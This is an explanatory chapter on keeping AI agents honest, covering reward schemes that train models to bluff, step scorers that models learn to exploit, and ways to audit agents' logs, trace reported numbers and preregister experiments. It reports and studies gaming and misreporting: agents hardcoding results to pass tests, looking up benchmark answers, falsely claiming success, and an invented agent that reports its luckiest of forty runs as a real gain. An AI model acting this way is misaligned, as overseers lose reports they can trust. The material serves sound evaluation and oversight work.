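The experiments mostly tested small models on puzzles, and the effect was weaker in some model families. But when these models were rewarded for results, their honesty varied largely by chance instead of steadily declining, so a developer would have to measure it in each trained model.

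### When bluffing pays better than trying

Some reward schemes give credit for claims that nobody can check. Suppose a model must decide whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, but no test can fully confirm the answer "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when training teaches a model to bluff in such cases. Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed failing input, and p the probability that an input the model proposes really makes the program fail. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b for certain, while trying earns pr on average. Trying therefore pays better if:

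pr / b > 1

One of their models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b.

They ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles, where a small model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded an unproved "yes", to imitate the answer "correct". They measured honesty as the share of "no" puzzles to which the model answered "no". No training run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20% or less.

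Honesty also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because practice improved the model's attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. Bluffs crowd out attempts, but each rewarded attempt teaches the model to make better ones, and honesty recovers if p rises quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. The model got no extra reward for improving, and every lottery run that started below 1 collapsed. A reward with the right average can therefore still train a model to bluff if it isn't based on checking the work.

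Correct programs complicate the picture, because "correct" is the right answer for them. Learning to say it there makes the model likelier to say it everywhere. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if:

pr / b > 1 + κ

Here κ is the relative strength of the pull from the correct programs, and p gives more weight to programs on which the model's answers still vary. As the model's answers on the correct programs become consistent, κ shrinks. Runs with a ratio just above 1 therefore drift towards bluffing at first and recover later.

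Raising the reward for the honest answer eventually backfires. At a ratio of 3, two code models became good at reporting bugs, but by the end of training they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. It worked better to start with a high reward and cut it once the model's attempts had improved. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models given the lower reward from the start.

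The same comparison applies to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend for evaluations. One model solved 70% of school mathematics problems. With one point for a right answer, it would score higher on average by abstaining once the penalty exceeded about 2.3 points. The model kept answering at a ratio equivalent to a three-point penalty, but at a ratio equivalent to a nine-point penalty it ended up saying it didn't know on nearly every problem, including many it could have solved.

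Bluffing models can still contain information that no longer appears in their answers. In ten collapsed models, a simple statistical reading of internal activity separated the "yes" puzzles from the "no" puzzles with an AUROC of at least 0.92. All these models were small, and each code result comes from a single run.

### How step scoring works

Process supervision rewards the steps by which a model reaches its answer. People label the steps of many solutions, and a second model, called a process reward model or step scorer, learns to predict their labels. Developers can then use its scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward the first model in training.

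Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used both kinds of feedback on school-level problems. Annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. To train the solver, the researchers had it propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. They then trained the solver on the finished solutions.

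Supervising the steps reduced wrong answers slightly and faulty reasoning more. A system trained only on final answers got 16.6% of the problems wrong. A system that was trained on human-written solutions and used a step scorer to choose among its own solutions got 14.1% wrong. Among the solutions with right answers, 12.4% of the first system's contained faulty reasoning, compared with 3.5% of the second's.

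Uesato and colleagues also got this benefit without step labels. When they used a scorer trained on final answers as the reward, the share with faulty reasoning was 5.5%. The scorer had learned to give sound reasoning high scores, which may happen only in simple arithmetic.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. They showed labellers mostly wrong solutions that the current scorer found convincing, since those revealed the most about its mistakes. The score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was correct:

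solution score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × …

A solution's score is the product of its steps' scores, so ten steps at 98% each give 82%, but if one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 8%. The system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step scorer picked a right answer 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61% for a majority vote.

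Lightman and colleagues did not use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result concerns selection. Given the same coverage, a step scorer was better at picking out a correct attempt.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers automated the labelling. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several projects that used Monte Carlo estimation. In this method, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. This saves labour but brings back part of the original problem, because a lucky guess that leads to the right answer gets a high score.

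### Scoring an agent's actions

A final score gives an agent little guidance about which of its many actions helped, and *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that agents that use tools therefore need accurate rewards for individual steps. Such rewards are harder to define for these agents than for mathematics. A web search that finds nothing might waste time, or it might rule out a possibility that had to be checked. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers often have to use the outcome of a run to estimate whether an action was right.

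Researchers have tried several kinds of step reward. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes one that rewards an agent for making the same tool call as a reference run, or a call that moves towards it, and another that estimates progress towards finishing the task. The first can penalise a good route that differs from the reference. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) instead scores each intermediate product on whether it meets the task's stated conditions and is supported by the run's recorded evidence, and keeps this score separate from the reward for the final answer. The best choice may depend on the model's size, since *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that smaller models benefit from staged rewards while larger models learn faster from simpler rewards.

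In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts scored 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. They gave a step +1 if it was correct and useful, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, such as opening a valid web address that failed to load. The zero avoids penalizing exploration, because an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to try things that fail. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

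The labels show that a run's result doesn't always reflect whether its steps were correct. In one set of tool-use tasks, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. In a set of research questions, 12% of the steps in successful runs were wrong.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best model agreed with the experts on 82% of steps and correctly identified the first mistake, or that there was none, in 66% of runs. The two models they examined most closely tended to approve too many steps and had the most trouble with neutral ones, whose value often becomes clear only later.

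Step scores helped to choose among attempts even though they were imperfect. Given eight attempts at each research question, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a correct one for 57% of the questions when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded. Adding its step scores raised this to 64%, while perfect selection would have reached 77%. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 53 questions, so the gain was only about four questions, but step scores also helped the other four judges.

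Scoring steps would not reliably expose the agent with forty near-identical training runs. Fan and colleagues' rules mark down an agent that repeats a failed action without changing its strategy. But this agent carried out each training run correctly, and a score of 59 is not an obvious failure, so a scorer would have to compare the final report with everything the agent did.

### What step scorers reward by mistake

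A solution can be correct at every step and still skip the analysis the problem was testing, for example by searching for a number instead. Ren and colleagues gave a step checker 109 solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut and 117 that reached it properly. The checker found no mistakes in 15% of the shortcut solutions, and it flagged 53% of the proper ones for small slips.

Scoring agents by their share of correct steps can also reward giving up. The smallest model in Fan and colleagues' study had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Harsh penalties for wrong steps would encourage early stopping too.

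A model in training can also learn to exploit the scorer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics, which are models that write criticisms of two answers to a request and name the better one. Rewarding a critic for naming the better answer is a weak test of its criticisms, since a guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticisms were flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked the better answer.

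The researchers therefore also rewarded a critic for making the same points as human reviewers. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human points that the critic also made. On 49 hand-labelled examples, recall had agreed with the labels 94% of the time, more than any other measure they tried. It failed as a reward because the critic learned to produce too many criticisms, and the critic's benchmark results got worse.

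Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also penalises extra points, and trained a second model to estimate the reward where no human criticisms existed. After long training, the critic began repeating the same criticisms. Its responses grew very long and its process reward rose, but it became worse at picking the better answer. In response, they told the model that compared the criticisms to check first for repetition.

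The process reward still improved the critic on all seven benchmarks in the main experiments, raising its score from 71.3% to 73.8% on the one that supplied the human criticisms. As one safeguard, the critic received this reward only when it had also picked the right answer. But a measure that works well on existing examples can fail once a model trains against it, so a developer has to keep checking the scorer against results the scorer doesn't determine.

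Better-designed rewards can block the simplest tricks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a step checker on failed runs, using the product of two rates as the reward: how often it leaves correct steps alone and how often it catches real mistakes. A checker that flags everything or nothing scores zero, while one with both rates at 80% scores 0.64. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned scorer with fixed program checks, for example that a step's output has the required form. Persuasive wording doesn't affect such a check, but output in the required form can still be useless.

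### Paying for an honest account

A developer can also keep the reward for the result unchanged and add a separate one for describing the work truthfully. The company in the example could score the agent's final report on whether it gives the number of training runs and explains how the agent chose the 64. An agent that made forty runs and reported them would earn full marks for honesty.

The reward for the result and the reward for honesty need to be independent. Suppose the result is worth one point, an honest account is worth h points, and the grader catches a concealed search 20% of the time and then awards nothing. If admitting the search forfeits the point for the result, the agent earns h by admitting it and 0.8(1 + h) on average by hiding it, so honesty earns more only if h is above 4. If the agent keeps that point, honesty earns 1 + h, which is always more. However, the agent still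 gets full credit for a lucky score it found by searching, so the honesty reward encourages it to disclose the search but doesn't discourage it from searching.

In their 2025 work on confessions, OpenAI researchers explicitly rewarded models for their reports. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such rewards can be effective. They consider direct rewards suitable when a developer can define the desired behaviour in advance and score it reliably without creating unwanted incentives.

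In their own coding experiments, rewarding admissions of failure made them more common, or brought them back, only while the model still admitted some failures. Once admissions had disappeared from its attempts, there were none to reward. An honesty reward added late in training may therefore have no effect.

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve honesty without defining it. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer in the right format, they penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. In a model with seven billion parameters, the share of failures falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share left unmentioned fell from 21% to 2%. That model also solved slightly more puzzles with the penalty, but smaller models solved fewer with it. The penalty can only preserve existing honesty, so the model has to be reporting its failures before this training begins.

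## Reading the transcript

A reward for honest reporting works only if the grader can tell honest reports from misleading ones, and the report alone rarely contains enough information to do so. An overseer who reads that a new method scored 64 has the same problem. Both need a reviewer, either a person or a program, to compare the report with the transcript and the files the agent produced.

To judge whether a success reflects competence, the reviewer needs to know how many attempts the agent made and what changed between them. The reviewer also needs to know when the agent chose what to report, whether its stated reason came before the result, and which attempt produced each number.

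### The log of the forty runs

The table is an invented extract from the log of the forty training runs. The agent's idea was to shrink the model's learning steps earlier in training. The right-hand column marks the revealing lines.

| Line | Entry | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reads the average score of the company's earlier models: 60 | The 60 in the report is an average |
| 12 | Plan: shrink the learning steps earlier. "Probably a small effect, but cheap to try." | The agent did not predict a gain of four points |
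| 31 | Run 1 finishes with a score of 59 | |
| 45 | Run 2, with the steps shrinking slightly later, finishes with 61 | |
| 203 | Reasoning: "These are all within noise. I'll keep going and see if one comes out higher." | The agent knows the scores differ by luck |
| 340 | Run 23 starts with the settings of run 22 and new random starting numbers | Nothing about the method has changed |
| 347 | Run 23 finishes with 64 | The 64 comes from a single run |
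| 598 | Run 40 finishes with 60 | There were forty attempts |
| 604 | Sorts the forty scores and opens the files of run 23 | The agent chose after seeing every result |
| 611 | Reasoning: "Why would this work? Smaller steps may let the model settle." | The explanation came after the result |
| 630 | Final report: "Shrinking the learning steps earlier raises the score from 60 to 64." | The report compares an average with a maximum |

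The agent settled on its method at line 12, before any training, but chose the evidence for it only at line 604. Line 203 is the most damaging, because there the agent recognised that the differences were noise and carried on. Owen and Bye found similar remarks in the transcripts from InnovationEval.

The reviewer should count explanations as well as runs. If the agent had written a different reason before each of the forty runs, one of those reasons would have come before the run that scored 64. Saved scores are a safer count of the runs than commands, because an agent can start all forty with one command.

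The forty scores in the log average 60. With a standard deviation of 2, an average of forty scores usually falls within about 0.6 points of the true value, so the reviewer can rule out a four-point gain without training another model.

### An auditor with and without the logs

A language model can do this kind of reading too. Luo and colleagues showed that two automated research systems choose results by their test scores. They also measured how much the logs help an auditor find four faults in the systems' projects: choosing easy test problems, letting test data into training, reporting a flattering measure, and selecting results by test score.

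For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand and changed the code and logs to match. The auditor, a lightweight 2025 model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the project's paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
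|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test problems | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. Selecting by test score is the fault closest to claiming credit after the fact. When the auditor also had the logs and code, it caught 67% of the projects with this fault, up from 32%, and false alarms barely changed.

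An auditor this accurate would still wrongly flag many projects in ordinary use. Suppose results were selected by test score in 100 of 1,000 projects. The auditor would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct. A stronger model would probably do better. But the experiment tested only faults that left traces in the logs, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that leaves none.

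The auditor always received the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Another experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests why a reviewer needs the code. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Three of the twenty projects by The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had evaluated its method on a subset of the data or on new data it had generated, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. It had not trained on the test data, which would be the obvious suspicion.

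### Real numbers in the wrong place

The benchmark *Into the Unknown* released the agents' working files and its judge's verdicts. Press coverage described the many integrity failures in the benchmark as fabrication, and *Beyond fabrication* set out to test that description.

The study first re-analysed all 540 judgments, four for each of the 135 papers. Of these, 450 recorded an integrity failure, 86 an incomplete submission and four a paper below the standard a scientist would expect. The failures were concentrated in criteria that compare the paper with the work. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the checks, and reported numbers did not trace to recorded outputs in 38%. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. The judge almost never found results written directly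 into the code or code copied from elsewhere (1% each).

It also recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks. Agents may rarely have selected their results, or the judge may rarely have noticed when they did. A judge can detect selective reporting only by looking for results that the paper leaves out.

The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three most similar entries in the agent's files, and could search further. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 real results, 158 came from the source the paper described, 47 appeared in the files only under a different run, metric or experiment, and six appeared nowhere. So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were in the files, or 81% after correcting for how the study sampled the numbers.

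Agents repeatedly reported a standard deviation as a mean, credited the new method with the baseline's score, or gave the result of one run as the average of several. The last mistake is close to what the agent in the example did with its 64. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 15 labels stayed the same.

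Some of the 47 numbers found in the files may still be inventions that matched by coincidence. When the study slightly changed reported numbers and searched the files for the altered values, about 88% matched something. An invented number would therefore usually have matched too, and the annotators would have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. Coincidence is unlikely when a baseline's exact score appears under the new method's name. It is more likely for a paper that reported an overhead factor of 1.57, because that value appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers, on the other hand, may be real results that the agent never saved.

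An agent that mixes up its results needs better records, and it could insert numbers into its report directly from labelled files instead of retyping them. These changes would do less to stop an agent that makes numbers up. In either case, an overseer shouldn't rely on the reported number.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Since almost any number appears somewhere in the files, finding it there proves little. In the labelled samples, a plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. *Beyond fabrication* therefore introduces a checker that also looks at what each number describes. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

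1. The checker extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to that number. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because writing a number down is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also disregards raw data.
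3. It scores each match by the words that the passage in the paper shares with the entry's label and file name.
4. It does the same for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best match scores at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower.

The score in the third step is:

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words in the passage))

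If a passage has eight distinct words, an entry has four, and they share three, together they have nine distinct words. The score is 3 / (3 × 2.83), or about 0.35.

One paper reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 for half of a chain of particles. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number, and the annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

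The checker certified 85 of the 211 real results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. It certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, a low recall. It missed some because a sentence that reports several results shares few words with any one entry.

An uncertified number may therefore still be true. In the papers the researchers set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable, so an overseer who rejected them all would have been wrong about most of them.

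Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, about 95%. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with the checker's seven. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. *Beyond fabrication* recommends using the checker to certify what it can, then a model to sort the rest for human review.

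The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. One of those seven was Claude Opus 5.5, whose integrity the benchmark's judge had rated almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria for traceable numbers to each paper, and the researchers hypothesize that it may have checked a few headline results and missed problems in the rest.

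Even a perfect version of this checker would confirm the best score from the forty training runs, because a model trained with the new method did achieve it.

### What transcripts reveal about test scores

Transcripts can also show whether an agent's score on a benchmark reflects its ability. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on nine models 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then used language models to search for specific behaviours in 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, which covered web research, scientific programming and the reproduction of published results. They checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

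Some successes had little to do with the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. On the web research tasks, some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On the other two benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The test could also be at fault. In a fourth benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, the official scaffold included real test problems among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after running the evaluation and discarded the results.

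The transcripts also showed competence that the scores didn't reflect. Agents on the web research benchmark had instructions not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it wasn't sure its evidence was sufficient. An overseer who saw only the blank response would have concluded that the agent couldn't find the answer.

Agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on easy tasks. The figures come from models from 2025 and earlier, so they may not apply to current agents.

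Kirgis and colleagues found a larger measurement error on the same airline benchmark. They read transcripts from 13 agents, beginning with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively often. Language models judged whether some failures should have counted as successes, and the researchers checked each task themselves. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

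When the 25 faulty tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about ten of the original 50 tasks and ten of the remaining 25, so the agents had almost never passed a faulty task in all five attempts. However, the search for faulty tasks started from failures, so it may have missed some that agents passed. If it did, 40% could be too high.

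The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally consistent across the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. A company whose customers argue would get much worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

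Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluations of agents are not credible without systematic log analysis. They advise reviewers to start with a specific question, confirm that the log contains everything needed to answer it, and test any model judge against human labels on transcripts not used to write its instructions. Reviewers should also compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents take shortcuts mostly on tasks they fail anyway, the shortcuts hardly inflate the score.

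Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent succeeded, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a leaked answer won't carry over. They also answer the objection that model judges are unreliable and would themselves need judges. They say that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader. That is plausible for a well-defined question, such as whether an agent opened a web page, but broader questions about integrity have proved harder.

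### Judges that disagree

*Beyond fabrication* tested this by having a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same criteria and instructions as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. The second judge passed 12 papers on integrity, and the official judge passed six. They disagreed about eight, and the second judge was more lenient on seven of those.

Each judge was nonetheless consistent with itself. The official judge gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of all criteria, but the two judges agreed with each other on only 82%. Running the same judge again therefore reduces random variation but does not correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

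The second judge was most lenient towards agents made by Anthropic, its developer, but that difference could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not explain the whole gap. Nobody settled which verdicts were right. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with openly available weights) in the same order, so an overseer can trust a large difference between agents under one judge more than the pass rate itself.

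Long transcripts are hard to review. A single transcript can run to a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and refining a judge's instructions means reading many transcripts more than once. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running the agents again. Even the checker, which needs no language model, failed to process 33 of the 135 papers, mostly because their files were too large. Long runs leave the most room for repeated attempts, so a reviewer who skips the largest files may miss the most extensive searches.

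### What the transcript leaves out

A reviewer can count only the attempts that someone recorded. An agent might start training runs on another machine, delegate them to a subagent whose transcript nobody saved, or continue a search from an earlier session. Other records can reveal missing attempts. If each training run takes three hours and the computing bill lists 120 hours, a transcript with only one run is incomplete.

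The agent's written reasoning is less reliable than its tool calls. *Beyond fabrication* cites 2023 research that found a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. GPT-6-Luna's mistaken denial in the immigration analysis is a recent example.

An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. If an agent writes that it will keep training until a score comes out higher, and then does so, its words and actions agree. If it writes that it chose a method on principle, the reviewer should still check whether it had already seen the scores. A transcript with no suspicious remarks is weak evidence that the agent didn't pick the best result after seeing the scores, because it can do so without commenting on it.

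Tool calls can also help predict whether an agent that fixed one bug could fix another. If the agent reproduced the error and traced it to one line, it used a procedure that might work on the next bug. If it copied an existing repair, it will need another one to copy for the next bug. A reviewer can distinguish these cases by reading one transcript, but can't tell how often the procedure works from that transcript alone.

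A clean transcript doesn't rule out luck either. Suppose an agent explains its method in advance, trains one model, scores 64 and reports that score. A useless method would reach 64 about once in fifty runs. If the company gave the same task to fifty agents and looked only at the best result, the company itself made the selection, and the winning agent's transcript would show no trace of it.

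## Committing before the run and testing again after it

A reviewer with a transcript has to reconstruct a choice the agent has already made. An overseer can make this easier, and sometimes unnecessary, by having the agent commit to certain decisions before it sees any results and by testing the chosen result again afterwards. Some of these measures keep the reported number from being inflated by picking the best attempt, while others leave the number inflated but let readers see the search behind it.

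### Decisions to make before the first run

The simplest commitment is to one answer. If the company scores only one final submission per task, it measures competence instead of coverage. However, it gives up any right answer that the agent found but did not submit. That makes little sense if a reliable checker could have identified the right answer.

An experiment leaves more choices open. Before the first of the forty training runs, the agent could have written this plan:

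- **Hypothesis:** shrinking the learning steps earlier raises the average score above 60.
- **Metric:** the average test score of all completed runs.
- **Attempts:** forty runs with identical settings and different random starting numbers. The agent repeats a crashed run once and records the crash.
- **Stopping rule:** stop after forty runs, whatever the scores.
- **Decision:** count the change as an improvement if the average is at least 60.7.

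An average of forty scores varies so little that a useless change would reach 60.7 just over 1% of the time, while a change worth one real point would reach it 83% of the time. This sensitive test would use the same amount of computing that produced a misleading 64. Like a stated confidence, the plan counts as evidence only if the agent wrote it before knowing the result.

A plan should also specify when and on what to measure. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), agents raised a system's main metric to 1.82 times that of a hand-tuned version. That figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates and is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average date. The paper discloses this, so readers can discount the figure, but they would not need to if the researchers had committed to reporting the average.

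Committing to an experiment before running it doesn't fix a bad design. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), few research agents check whether their design can test their hypothesis. An agent that changes the method, the data and a setting at once can't tell which change raised the score, even if it planned all three in advance.

### Preregistration for people and for agents

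Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. It spread through psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who experiment on AI agents should preregister too.

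The proposal addresses human experimenters. In the studies it covers, a person puts a language model through an economic game or a moral dilemma and records its responses. The agent is the subject, and only the person could select among the results. To show how much room there is for such selection, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three kinds of instructions and several other reasonable choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse.

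Vaccaro lists about thirty such freedoms. Most have a counterpart when the agent runs the experiment, and the last column of the table gives examples from the forty training runs.

| Freedom | A person experimenting on an agent | An agent doing its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Retry rules | Repeats a question after a refusal if that helps the result | Restarts only the runs that are scoring badly |
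| Choice among metrics | Tries accuracy, pass@k and others, and reports the best | Reports whichever test favours the new method |
| Number of samples | Collects varying numbers of responses and reports selectively | Adds runs until the average clears the bar |
| Exclusions | Removes responses by a rule invented afterwards | Dismisses low scores as faulty runs |
| Unreported pilots | Refines the design in trials that nobody hears about | Leaves early runs out of the report |

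The proposed template prevents these by having researchers state the exact model versions, the full wording of the instructions, retry limits, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They also report how many versions they tried beforehand, since they could otherwise try several and register only the one that worked.

Much of this template would suit an agent, but it would have to be enforced differently. A researcher has to attest that data collection has not begun, and risks their reputation if that is false. Reputation is a weak restraint on an agent, and an agent's own account of its choices can be wrong. But the overseer controls the agent's environment, so software can store the plan where the agent can't edit it and block any training run until the plan exists. The overseer can also give the finished plan to a fresh copy of the agent that has never seen the pilot results.

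Fujimura (2026) tried something close to this in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. An agent built on GPT-6.1-Sol chose its own research question, saved its plans before the experiments that used them, and kept a record that it was supposed to add to but never change. A second agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, then reran the study from the files and checked that the plans came before the results. Fujimura reports all five runs in the evaluation, and two of the five main results were negative or null.

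In one run, the agent asked whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands that have similar water conditions. It planned control tests with scrambled data and wrote down in advance how their results should qualify its conclusion. The scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent presented the improvement in its draft without applying this rule. The reviewer caught the omission, and the final paper concluded that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". In another run, the draft's summary led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had come out differently. The plans did not prevent selective reporting in either draft, but the reviewer could check the drafts against them.

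### A ledger of every attempt

A ledger lists every attempt with its settings, result and status, including those that crashed or that someone stopped. It gives readers the number of attempts and the spread of results, which they need to judge whether a score is inflated, but it doesn't correct the score.

Agent research rarely supplies this information. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular collections of software for training and evaluating agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, hit an error or been skipped. Most dropped failures without showing a count, some included them in the score, and others logged them where a reader of the score would not see them.

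They also documented 37 cases in which two reporting rules can give different figures for success, cost or timing on the same or closely matched evidence. For example, two coding agents built on GPT-4o attempted the same 500 software problems. One submitted no patch for 50 of them, and the other for four. The second agent leads by 15.6 percentage points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 points if only submitted patches are scored. On a set of machine-learning contests, the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if they only had to beat the median entry, and 13.3% if they had to win a gold medal.

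The proposed remedy is the rollout card, a published bundle containing the full record of each run, the rules behind each score, and a list of what each score leaves out. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent selective reporting. A researcher can still publish a perfect card for the best batch of runs and never mention the others.

Ledgers can also become too long to use. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent logged every hypothesis, including the rejected ones, and had to reread the whole log at the start of each session. The log eventually outgrew what the agent could attend to, so it also wrote a short summary of what it had learned. The summary helps the agent, but an overseer should keep the full log, because summarising gives the agent another chance to choose what to report.

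### The winner of forty, run five more times

Suppose the company doubts the 64 and trains five new models with the winning settings and new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting point and the order of the data. If the method does nothing, the new scores will scatter around 60. They might be 61, 58, 60, 62 and 59, which average 60. The drop from 64 doesn't mean the method has become worse, because the agent picked the 64 partly for its luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new runs.

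The company must leave the 64 out of the new average, because including it would bring back some of the selected luck. With the five scores above, including the 64 would raise the average to 60.7.

The new average must exceed 60 by a margin that depends on the number of new runs and on how often the company is willing to accept a useless method. The table assumes, as before, that scores have a standard deviation of 2 and that the old method's true average is known to be 60.

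| New runs | Gap a useless method exceeds 5% of the time | 1% of the time | 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With five new runs, an average of 61.5 would be reasonable evidence of an improvement, and 62.1 would be strong evidence. If the company knows the old method's average from only five runs, the gaps needed between the old and new averages grow by about 40%, so reasonable evidence would require an average of 62.1 instead of 61.5.

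A real but small improvement can easily fail this test. If the method adds one point, five new runs will average 61.5 or more only about 30% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, use a standard rule of thumb for the number of runs each method needs:

runs per method = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)²

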